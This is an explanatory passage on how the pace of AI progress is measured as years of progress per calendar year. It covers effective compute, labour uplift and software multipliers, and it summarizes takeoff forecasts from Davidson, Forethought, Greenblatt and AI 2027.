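# The pace of AI progress as a multiple of calendar time

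## What a year of AI progress per year means

Forecasters often state the pace of AI progress in years of progress per calendar year. A year of progress is the amount AI systems improve in one calendar year of a stated reference period, so the rate in that period is one. The rate is two if models improve as much in twelve months as they did in twenty-four months of the reference period, and one half if they improve only as much as they did in six months of it. Rates well above one come up mostly in discussions of automated research, where AI systems do part of the work of improving their successors.

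AI capability has no natural unit, so a year of progress is defined by comparison with past advances. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives two examples that each took about three years: the advance from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to ChatGPT, and the advance from ChatGPT to o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Three years of progress in one year would mean an advance of that size within twelve months.

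The same language appeared in the press in November 2026 with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quoted its estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing what pace counts as one year of progress per year, and whether it describes the speed of the researchers, the software they produce or AI capability as a whole. Writers on the subject have used nearly the same words for all three.

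### Why the scale is logarithmic

A developer can get a better model by training with more compute (more arithmetic on more chips) or by finding better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more capability from the same chips. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. If a company trains with four times the compute of an earlier model, and its methods have meanwhile become three times as efficient, effective compute has risen twelvefold. Anthropic has sometimes called such software gains "compute multipliers", according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

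Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add:

log (effective compute) = log (training compute) + log (software efficiency)

Effective compute is measured on a logarithmic scale, so growth rates add, and a rise from 1 to 10 counts for as much as a rise from 10 to 100. Steady progress means that effective compute grows by the same ratio every year. This scale makes sense because each doubling of effective compute in recent years has improved what models can do by a roughly similar amount. Forethought assumes that this will continue. If it didn't, a year's worth of growth in effective compute would no longer be a year's worth of progress in any sense that matters to a user.

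Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress are a thousandfold increase and six years a millionfold. It also assumes that compute and software each supplied half of recent progress on a logarithmic scale, which means each contributed a factor of about 3.2 a year (3.2 times 3.2 is about ten). These figures are rough, and they don't fully match the simulation in the same paper, which starts with software efficiency doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold a year. The paper's "software" includes fine-tuning and techniques that developers apply when a model runs, which may explain part of the gap. Converting years of progress back into effective compute is approximate at best.

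Outsiders rarely know a company's effective compute, so they look at test results. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why a single test is a poor measure. Models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, and scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, addresses this by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so the harder tests still separate two models after both have reached the top score on the easy ones. AECI is Anthropic's internal version. The zero of such an index is arbitrary, so progress has to be measured by the difference between two scores, not their ratio. A steady pace is an equal number of points each year, and a rate of two is twice as many points a year as in the reference period.

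Another measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually one half. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. To cover models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR pooled three sets of tasks and graded each task by how long a human expert needs for it. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. A one-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, and a model may finish such a task in minutes.

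*METR Time Horizons* compares METR's older estimate, that time horizons double every seven months, with a newer fit to models from 2024 and 2025, in which they double about every 3.5 months. Time horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 a year at the first rate and about ten at the second. The yearly growth factor is about three times as large, but the pace has only doubled, because progress is measured on a logarithmic scale and twice as many doublings fit into a year.

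The measured rate of AI progress can differ from one metric to another. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the possibility that models are acquiring general skills for long, independent work, which would make scores on tests of such work grow faster than exponentially. Time horizons would then accelerate even if research itself went at a constant speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four capability metrics and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration but the fourth did not, which is a reason not to rely on a single metric.

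### Two things that can count as one

Most measured rates use the pace of a past period as their baseline. For METR's assessment of Anthropic, that period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data for such a baseline already exist, but the resulting rate depends on the dates chosen. For example, a developer whose models double their time horizon every 3.5 months has a rate of two against the older seven-month trend, but a rate of one against the trend of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI attributes the recent acceleration to reasoning models, so a baseline period that includes them gives a lower rate for the same progress than one that ends before they arrived.

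Rates below one are also possible on this baseline. *METR Time Horizons* includes a scenario in which the trend slows back to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. The rate would then be one half, so models would still improve, but a calendar year would bring only six months of progress at the 2024 and 2025 pace.

A comparison with the past also doesn't identify what caused a change. Todd considers several explanations for a jump in Anthropic's scores that don't involve AI doing research. The company had lagged on the ECI and may have caught up. It may also have used an unusually large amount of compute for training. He notes that its model Claude Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A jump of that kind brings forward progress that would have come later, and it cannot recur every year. AI-attributable acceleration is the part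 of a speed-up that AI causes by doing research, excluding the effects of extra compute, staff and money.

The alternative baseline is the pace that humans would reach now without AI help. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this baseline to define its multiplier. It compares two versions of the leading AI project, one in which AI speeds up the work on algorithms and one in which it does not. The multiplier is the number of weeks the second version would need to match one week of progress in the first. Staff and computing supply in the second version follow their historical growth trends, so the baseline is a projection and does not depend on the people the company actually employs that week.

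Nobody can observe the project without AI, and it is hard to specify what such a project may do. Developers already use models to generate training data and to grade other models' answers during training, and it is unclear whether a project "without AI" could do the same. A reader of *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* objected that training reasoning models might not work without such help. If so, a fairly modest earlier model may already have more than doubled research labour under the post's definition, which was plainly not the intent. The author replied that he meant to count only work that employees would otherwise do, and granted that this made the definition less precise. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow AI a "static role", for instance as a source of synthetic data or as the subject of an experiment, but don't allow it to improve the methods or choose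 the experiments. This distinction is reasonable, but careful people could still disagree about how to classify a given activity.

The cut-off dates also differ. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude AI systems from after 2024, while the post on capability levels compares with the systems available to the public in January 2023. The comparison stops working at very high levels, because if AI makes discoveries that unaided people never could have made, the number of human weeks that equal one AI week is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this problem but don't claim to solve it.

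The two baselines agree for as long as humans working alone would keep up the old pace. In general,

rate against the past = rate against no-AI × (pace now without AI ÷ past pace)

Two invented cases show how much the rate of progress measured against a no-AI baseline can differ from the rate measured against the past. Suppose that ideas have become harder to find, so unaided researchers would now manage only 0.6 of the old pace. AI that doubles their pace brings the rate to 2 against the no-AI baseline but only 1.2 against the past. The company could truthfully report a doubling even though a chart of its progress would barely steepen. Now suppose that AI contributes nothing, but training compute grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, which doubles its growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute supplied half of baseline progress, the rate against the past rises to 1.5 (leaving aside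 any help that the extra chips give to experiments), while the rate against the no-AI baseline stays at 1.

The first case is less unusual than it may seem. According to Cotra, each new software gain takes more work than the one before, and in the years before AI helped much, companies offset this by growing their staff at a roughly constant exponential rate and by adding compute. The old pace of one therefore depended on growing inputs. If companies froze staff and compute, the pace of unaided humans would fall below one within a few years.

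### Labour, software and the whole

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the uplift as four if a company would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which it has no AI but every technical employee does four hours of fully productive work in each hour. The speedup applies to meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding.

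People easily mistake several better-known numbers for labour uplift. One is how many times more staff a company would need to replace its AI. This overstates the uplift, because a company four times as large gets much less than four times as much done. Another is how long last week's work would have taken by hand, which is too high because people with AI do many low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A third is the share of code that AI writes, which is a poor guide to any speed-up.

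Labour is one input to better software, and compute for experiments is the other. The software multiplier says how many times faster than the baseline algorithms, data and training methods improve. Redwood Research suggests a simple relation for moderate speed-ups:

software multiplier = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth factor of experiment compute)^0.45

With experiment compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 4 gives a software multiplier of about 2.15. The exponents on labour and compute are guesses, and the post treats 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, as somewhat plausible. With a labour exponent of 0.7, the same uplift gives a multiplier of 2.6, and with 0.3 it gives 1.5. How much a shortage of compute slows progress is therefore one of the main points on which forecasters disagree, even when they agree about how useful AI is to a researcher.

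*AI 2027* uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster AI software progresses than it would without help from AI. The multiplier excludes growth in training compute.

The overall multiplier says how many times faster than the baseline AI capabilities as a whole improve, from compute and software together. Let s be software's share of baseline progress. If training compute keeps growing as before, it contributes 1 − s each year, exactly as it used to. Software contributes its old share times its multiplier. So

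overall multiplier = (1 − s) + s × software multiplier

If software's share of AI progress, s, is 0.5, tripling the pace of software progress (improvements to algorithms, data and training methods) only doubles the overall pace, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Sources disagree on s. Forethought assumes one half, Redwood Research about two thirds, and the older post on capability levels two fifths.

| Software's share of baseline progress | Source of the share | Overall multiplier if software progress triples | Software multiplier needed to double the whole |
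|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 1/2 | Forethought | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2/3 | Redwood Research | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Cotra's estimate that a doubled overall pace requires software to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast corresponds to the last two rows.

A single speed-up can therefore be described by three quite different numbers. In Redwood Research's worked example, a labour uplift of 4 becomes a software multiplier of about 2.15 and an overall multiplier of about 1.75, so people who quote 4 and 1.75 may be describing the same company in the same week. Specialists can also stop at different steps in the calculation. For Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a doubled pace of research and development corresponds to a labour uplift of about 3.5, while for Redwood Research a doubled overall pace corresponds to 5.3. Both use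 the same formula for software, but Redwood Research adds a step for training compute.

If the growth rate of training compute changes, the overall multiplier becomes (1 − s) × c + s × software multiplier, where c is the new growth rate as a multiple of the old, again in logarithms. When compute stops growing, c is zero and only the software term is left. This is why Forethought, which holds compute constant in its simulations, equates three years of total progress with six years of software progress. With constant compute and s at one half, software that improves at its old pace gives an overall multiplier of 0.5, so AI has to double the pace of software progress to bring the multiplier back to one.

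Labour uplift can also fall below one. Kwa mentions a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20 percent on average, though the developers believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

Growth in experiment compute can also make a rate look larger than the pace of progress it will support. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which on the exponents above raises research input about 1.6-fold a year without any contribution from AI. He then considers compute growing eightfold over two years while labour uplift reaches about 3.5, and finds that research would go 5.1 times faster. AI contributes a factor of 2 and compute the remaining 2.5. The 5.1 figure is correct for research input, but it describes progress relative to a past period only if ideas get no harder to find in those two years. If Cotra is right about how the old pace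 came about, some of the growth in compute only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and an outsider would measure a rate lower than 5.1.

### From rates to a trajectory

The years of progress in a multi-year forecast are the sum of each interval's rate multiplied by its length in calendar years. If the rate varies continuously, the total is the area under the rate curve. The numbers that follow illustrate this arithmetic and are not forecasts.

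If AI makes 1 year of progress in the first calendar year, 2 in the second and 5 in the third, it makes 8 years of progress in total, more than half of it in the last year. Accelerating progress is typically concentrated near the end like this, so overestimating the rate by 10% in the final months changes the total more than overestimating it by 10% in the first months.

Total progress also depends on how the rate changes within each year. Suppose the rate starts at 1 and doubles yearly. If each calendar year keeps its opening rate, the total after three years is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. If the rate rises smoothly, it is 2^t after t years, and the three-year total is (2³ − 1) ÷ ln 2, or about 10.1. The two forecasts differ by about three years of progress, even though they share a starting rate and a doubling time. If a year of progress means a tenfold increase in effective compute, that gap is a factor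 of more than a thousand. To interpret a table of yearly rates, a reader therefore needs to know whether the entries are opening values or averages.

The same caution applies to a rate measured over the past twelve months, because it is an average. If the average was 2 and the rate doubled smoothly during the year, it began at about 1.4 and ended at about 2.8. A constant rate would have ended at 2. The yearly total is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to tell them apart, but forecasts extrapolated from the rate at the end of the year will be very different.

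Another error is to take a simple average of the rates when estimating how long a known amount of progress will take. Suppose a milestone is six years of progress away, with half of that progress at rate 1 and half at rate 5. The first three years of progress take three calendar years and the other three take 0.6, for a total of 3.6. The average rate is therefore 6 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.67, because the slow stretch takes up most of the time and so gets most of the weight in the average. A simple average of the two rates is 3, which gives an estimate of two years. That would be correct only if each rate lasted for the same number of months.

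In their milestone-based forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans alone would need to get from one level of capability to the next. They then shorten that time using a multiplier that grows exponentially between its values at the two levels. The result depends on whether the multiplier grows exponentially with progress or with calendar time. If it rises from 1 to 5 over six years of progress, the transition takes about 3.0 calendar years in the first case and about 2.4 in the second.

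These sums also work only if every year contains the same amount of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of chips in their human-only years, so diminishing returns make each year's progress smaller than the last. In a past year such as 2024, budgets and staffs were growing. Ten human-only years may therefore equal far fewer than ten years like 2024, which would make a multiplier of ten, measured in human-only years, less dramatic than it sounds.

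## 2023 to 2025: models of research done entirely by AI

In 2023 AI did little AI research, so an estimate of how fast automated research would go had to come from a model. Tom Davidson built one in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published. He asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

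In this model, the effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, computation per dollar and dollars spent. Human investment raises all three. AI raises them further by helping to improve software and chips and by enlarging the economy that pays for training. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the transition takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with AI's help, so effective compute grows about 2.5 times as fast on average as without AI. This is an overall multiplier against a no-AI baseline, but it is broader than most because part of it comes from better chips and higher spending. When Davidson varied his assumptions, the median transition took about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

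### Partial automation

Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. Researchers then have twice as much time for each remaining task, and AI at least matches their old output on the others, so total output doubles. Copies of AI are cheap, so AI soon does far more on its half than people ever did. That raises output further, but only to a limit, because research needs all of its tasks and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing too little of another. Davidson's best guess is that this bottleneck limits the further gain to fourfold, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating half the tasks therefore raises research output between twofold and eightfold.

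If AI automates a share x of the tasks, the gain is between 1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³. The exponent of 3 comes from Davidson's assumption about how poorly tasks substitute for one another, and he described the evidence for that assumption as only weakly relevant.

| Share of tasks automated | Gain if AI only matches human output on its tasks | Gain with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
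| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

At 90%, the same formulas give 10 and 1,000. Tasks that still need people limit the overall pace, and that limit rises steeply as the last of them disappear, so most of the acceleration comes late. The gains are also short-run, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner and the pace then drops back. Some inputs come from neither people nor AI, namely machines and equipment in hardware research and the chips used to run experiments in software research.

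The model's baseline was slow by later standards. Davidson deliberately assumed that software for training highly capable AI doubles in quality only every 2.5 years. Even with AI's help, effective compute in the model grows 10,000-fold over five years, or about 6.3-fold a year, which is less than the tenfold a year that Forethought treated as ordinary progress in 2025. A multiplier of 2.5 in the 2023 model therefore means slower growth in effective compute than a multiplier of one in Forethought's.

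### Why progress accelerates or fades

Davidson also guessed in 2023 that AI would go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, but he hadn't modelled that period closely. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, starts at the point where AI can do all the work of AI research. They hold the number of chips fixed and ask whether progress keeps getting faster. They define a software intelligence explosion as accelerating progress that comes from AI improving AI software and needs no additional hardware.

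Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, which speeds up research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers, and every AI system writes one paper a month. The model starts with one system, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months to write them, and if the one after that needs 18, four systems take four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, while the number of systems only doubles.

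If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. These intervals add up to eight months, when efficiency in the toy model becomes infinite, though real software would run into physical limits first.

The returns to research, r, express the same contest as one number, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At r = 1, every doubling of software needs twice as much research as the last. A workforce that has also doubled finishes it in the same time, so growth is steadily exponential. The general rule is

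length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Doublings get shorter when r is above one, because the exponent is negative, and longer when r is below one. In the toy model, tripling the papers corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and multiplying them by 1.5 corresponds to an r of about 1.7.

If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling lasts 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare, very roughly, with the current yearly gain from software and hardware together. Progress can therefore match or exceed today's pace for a year even while it is slowing. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months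 if r stayed constant, which it can't do near a limit.

### How researchers estimated r

Because r compares research input with software output, researchers can estimate it from past human research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced a 2024 paper by Besiroglu and co-authors that developed new techniques for doing this. For computer vision, they compared growth in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in the field, which they used as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

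The central estimates of r for the other fields they analysed were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson add a cruder estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, based on the median class of algorithm becoming 28% more efficient a year while employment and degrees in computing grew about 7% a year.

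Headcounts don't capture changes in the quality of researchers. The vision data also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the feedback depends on how much work the trained model does on a given stock of chips. More seriously, compute grew throughout the period, so more and larger experiments may have produced some of the gains that are attributed to researchers here. Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4 after allowing for better capabilities and for improvements made after the main training run. If hardware stops growing, they lower this to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold for acceleration.

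### The simulation

In a Forethought paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden turn this argument into years of progress per year. In their model, full automation means that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed. That is 900 times as much labour, but 30 researchers working at once get less than 30 times as much done, since they duplicate work and wait for one another's results. Under the paper's median assumptions, the 30 copies are worth about 7.7 researchers, and multiplying by their speed gives about 230 times as much effective labour. Davidson and Houlden give labour and experiment compute equal weight, so they calculate that software would progress about 15 times as fast, which is the square root of 230.

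Five AI researchers, asked directly about the same definition, gave answers that implied a software multiplier of about 10. Their answers about individual sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, together implied 28. A calculation based on how much researchers thought having a tenth of the compute would slow them down gave 21, and *AI 2027* gave 5 for a weaker system and 417 for a stronger one. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would have made some of the easy gains before full automation. With compute held constant, a software multiplier of 8 is an overall multiplier of 4.

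For r they start from the computer vision estimate and adjust it in steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware with easy discoveries | 1.7 |
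| Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The final median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and it depends heavily on judgement. The starting point comes from computer vision data, but the paper's corrections determine whether the median is above or below one. Without the first upward adjustment, the median would be about 0.6, and without the correction for hardware scale, it would be about 2.1.

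The last important input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They estimate that human learning over a lifetime takes roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and they suppose that training the fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸. AI training would have to improve by four factors of ten to be as efficient as human learning, or by two to six with the uncertainty included. They then guess that human learning is another four to ten factors of ten short of the limit, because people see little data for the size of their brains, spend only part of their time on relevant material and have to communicate through slow language. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at tenfold a year. No historical gain in training efficiency that they cite is nearly this large, and they call the distance to the limit a massive remaining uncertainty.

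In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. This rule is the same as before except for p, which measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research and has a median of 0.3. A low p makes acceleration much gentler. With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the one before, and r falls below one after a sixth of the distance to the limit. With every input at its median, the recursion gives about four years of progress in the first year, and the pace peaks only 25% to 30% above its starting level, so nearly all of the speed comes from the initial jump.

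Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations of inputs at random and counted how often progress exceeded a given amount. The table compares their results with the chance that the initial speed-up alone would be enough to exceed that amount if the pace then stayed constant. That chance follows from their assumed range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up.

| Progress | Period | Probability in the simulation | Probability at a constant initial pace |
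|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results closely match the assumed initial speed-up, because runs that accelerate after a modest start roughly cancel out those that fade after a fast one. The 57% therefore depends more on the initial speed-up than on r. Feedback matters much more for short bursts, so the chance of ten years of progress within four months depends heavily on r and the limits.

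The paper also reports two variants of the model. The first uses some of the software gains to shorten training runs, as fast progress would require, and its results are barely different. In the second, AI helps gradually over five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. This variant also starts further from the limit and has a higher median r of 1.7, so the increase doesn't show that gradual automation itself speeds up progress. No version gives much chance of thirty years of progress in one year, which would take thirty factors of ten in efficiency or a new kind of progress outside the model.

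### Whether researchers can replace compute

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a company with a thousand times as many researchers may only have a longer queue for the same machines. Davidson and Houlden partly account for this, because a hundredfold increase in labour raises research input only tenfold in their model. But they assume that each further hundredfold increase raises it another tenfold, without limit. The objection is that at some point extra labour adds almost nothing.

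Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 1, Forethought's assumption, more labour always adds something. Above one, labour can largely replace compute. Below one, the two are complements, and the scarcer input caps progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for a software intelligence explosion in each case. If σ is above one, explosive growth requires returns on total research input to be greater than one. If σ equals one, the returns must exceed one after discounting for labour's share, which is Davidson and Houlden's condition on r. If σ is below one, progress becomes explosive only if ideas get so much easier to find as software improves that a constant human workforce could also set off an explosion. Whitfill and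 Wu find this fairly implausible.

A σ below one rules out endless acceleration but may still permit a large speed-up. If labour and compute have equal weight and start in balance, unlimited labour can raise research input by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). That limit is 2 when σ is 0.5, 4 when it is two thirds, and 512 when it is 0.9. Whether the bottleneck counts against a multiplier of 8 therefore depends on how strong it is.

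To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies shift strongly from people to chips when compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, then one can easily replace the other. They regressed compute per employee on this relative price and got a σ of 2.58, well into the range where labour can replace compute.

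A second version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave a σ of −0.10. In the theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The versions give different results because the price of a unit of compute fell steeply while the size of the largest models grew even faster. Chips became cheap relative to researchers, and companies bought far more of them per employee, which looks as if they were substituting chips for researchers. But the price of a single experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments, as they would if the experiments were essential.

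Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the frontier version, this assumption fixes the number of experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the close fit is partly a result of the assumption. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

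Eth and Davidson had suggested several ways around the bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed per experiment, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could be used to choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run and stop a run once the result is clear.

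The point about cheaper experiments is weaker if the useful ones are near the frontier. As Whitfill and Wu note, a better algorithm makes both the experiment and the frontier model more efficient, so the number of frontier-scale experiments stays the same. Small experiments help only if researchers get better at extrapolating from them, because a constant ability to extrapolate leaves σ unchanged. The dispute is largely about whether AI would be much better than people at predicting full-scale results from small tests, which price data from years when people did the research can't show.

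Another criticism concerns the value of r. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compute accounts for about two thirds of research input at a leading lab. This reduces the returns to labour about threefold, to below one, so progress would fade after full automation even at Forethought's σ of one. The post proposes settling the question by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. The question was still open a year later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute among the possible brakes on the feedback, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it out of its model.

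### The slowed company

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland examine the bottleneck by asking how much a company would lose if its researchers had far less time, and how much another would gain if its researchers had far more. Their three imaginary companies have the same total compute, equal to ten million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

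| Company | Working time | Employees | Quality of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | None above the present median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | As at a leading company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if cutting labour this much slows research at least tenfold, a similar increase should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20 times. These figures are software multipliers because they refer to algorithmic progress. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do terribly but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at exactly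 the present amount.

One explanation Greenblatt and Lifland consider is that large teams suffer more from duplication, which is why AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many employees as NormalCorp while SlowCorp has only five times fewer. A week is also an awkward length of time for human work, because people lose much of it to starting up and switching tasks. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this makes SlowCorp look worse than a fair comparison would. SlowCorp would also be held back by methods developed for a different balance of people and chips, whereas a fairer version would have developed its methods for the balance it has.

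The main explanation is that companies already balance their spending on labour and compute. The analogy given is a wheat farm, which loses most of its crop if it loses nearly all of its water, but gains little from a hundred times more water without more land. Similarly, in the formula for complements with equal weights and a σ of 0.5, cutting labour a hundredfold reduces research input about fiftyfold, while increasing labour a hundredfold doesn't quite double it. The inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp is sound if σ is close to one but badly wrong if σ is much lower, so the thought experiment alone can't settle the dispute about compute.

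Greenblatt replies that the field has progressed with widely varying amounts of compute, without depending on a narrow balance between the inputs. Researchers in 2025 had more than ten million times as much compute as in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared. This is evidence against a bottleneck in raw compute, but weaker evidence against a bottleneck in frontier experiments, because models grew along with compute and the number of such experiments may have changed little. The same difficulty accounts for the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

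If AutomatedCorp's software multiplier is above 20, Greenblatt and Lifland think at least three years of overall progress would be hard to avoid in the following year. They add that the number of years depends on when automation arrives. Greenblatt expects growth in compute to slow by about 2030, which would slow ordinary progress too. The same acceleration after that date might amount to fewer years of progress measured at the 2024 pace, but more measured at the 2031 pace.

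Greenblatt has separately estimated progress in the first year after full automation, assuming it happens around 2029 and the company goes as fast as it can. He imagines about 15,000 AI researchers working at 60 times human speed, replacing a human staff equivalent to about 600 top researchers. After a discount for parallel work, he counts this as about 350 times as much labour. He takes the square root, 19, and lowers it to a software multiplier of about 15. He expects the pace to rise further before it falls. His median estimate for the year is a millionfold increase in effective compute, or about five years of progress, with a 25% chance of less than two years and a 25% chance of more than ten.

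Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which leaves out growth in compute, gives an 18% chance of ten years or more. The two forecasts are close, but this is weak confirmation because Greenblatt drew heavily on Davidson's work and also gives labour and compute equal weight with a σ of one. If experiments limit research more than these assumptions imply, both forecasts are too high.

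## April 2025: AI 2027's sequence of milestones and multipliers

Forethought's simulation begins once AI can do all the work of AI research. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, begins its acceleration earlier, when AI writes all the code but people still decide which experiments are worth running. A fictional company, OpenBrain, gets from there to superintelligence in nine months. In the scenario's takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain why they consider this pace plausible. They divide the path into three gaps between four milestones, give each milestone a software multiplier, and estimate each gap separately. They hold training compute fixed throughout and assume the first milestone arrives in March 2027, as in the story.

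| Milestone | What the AI can do | Software multiplier | Date in the scenario | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research | 5 | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job | 25 | August 2027 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
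| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 | December 2027 | April 2028 |

The first three milestones also require the company to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has researchers, with each agent finishing its tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best person. For the superhuman coder, the company must be able to do this with 5% of its compute.

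AI 2027 also defines "far better". It expresses the skill gap between a company's median researcher and its best one as a ratio, and the superintelligent AI researcher is above the best researcher by that ratio twice over. Superintelligence meets a similar standard in every field, compared with that field's professionals.

### Where the multipliers come from

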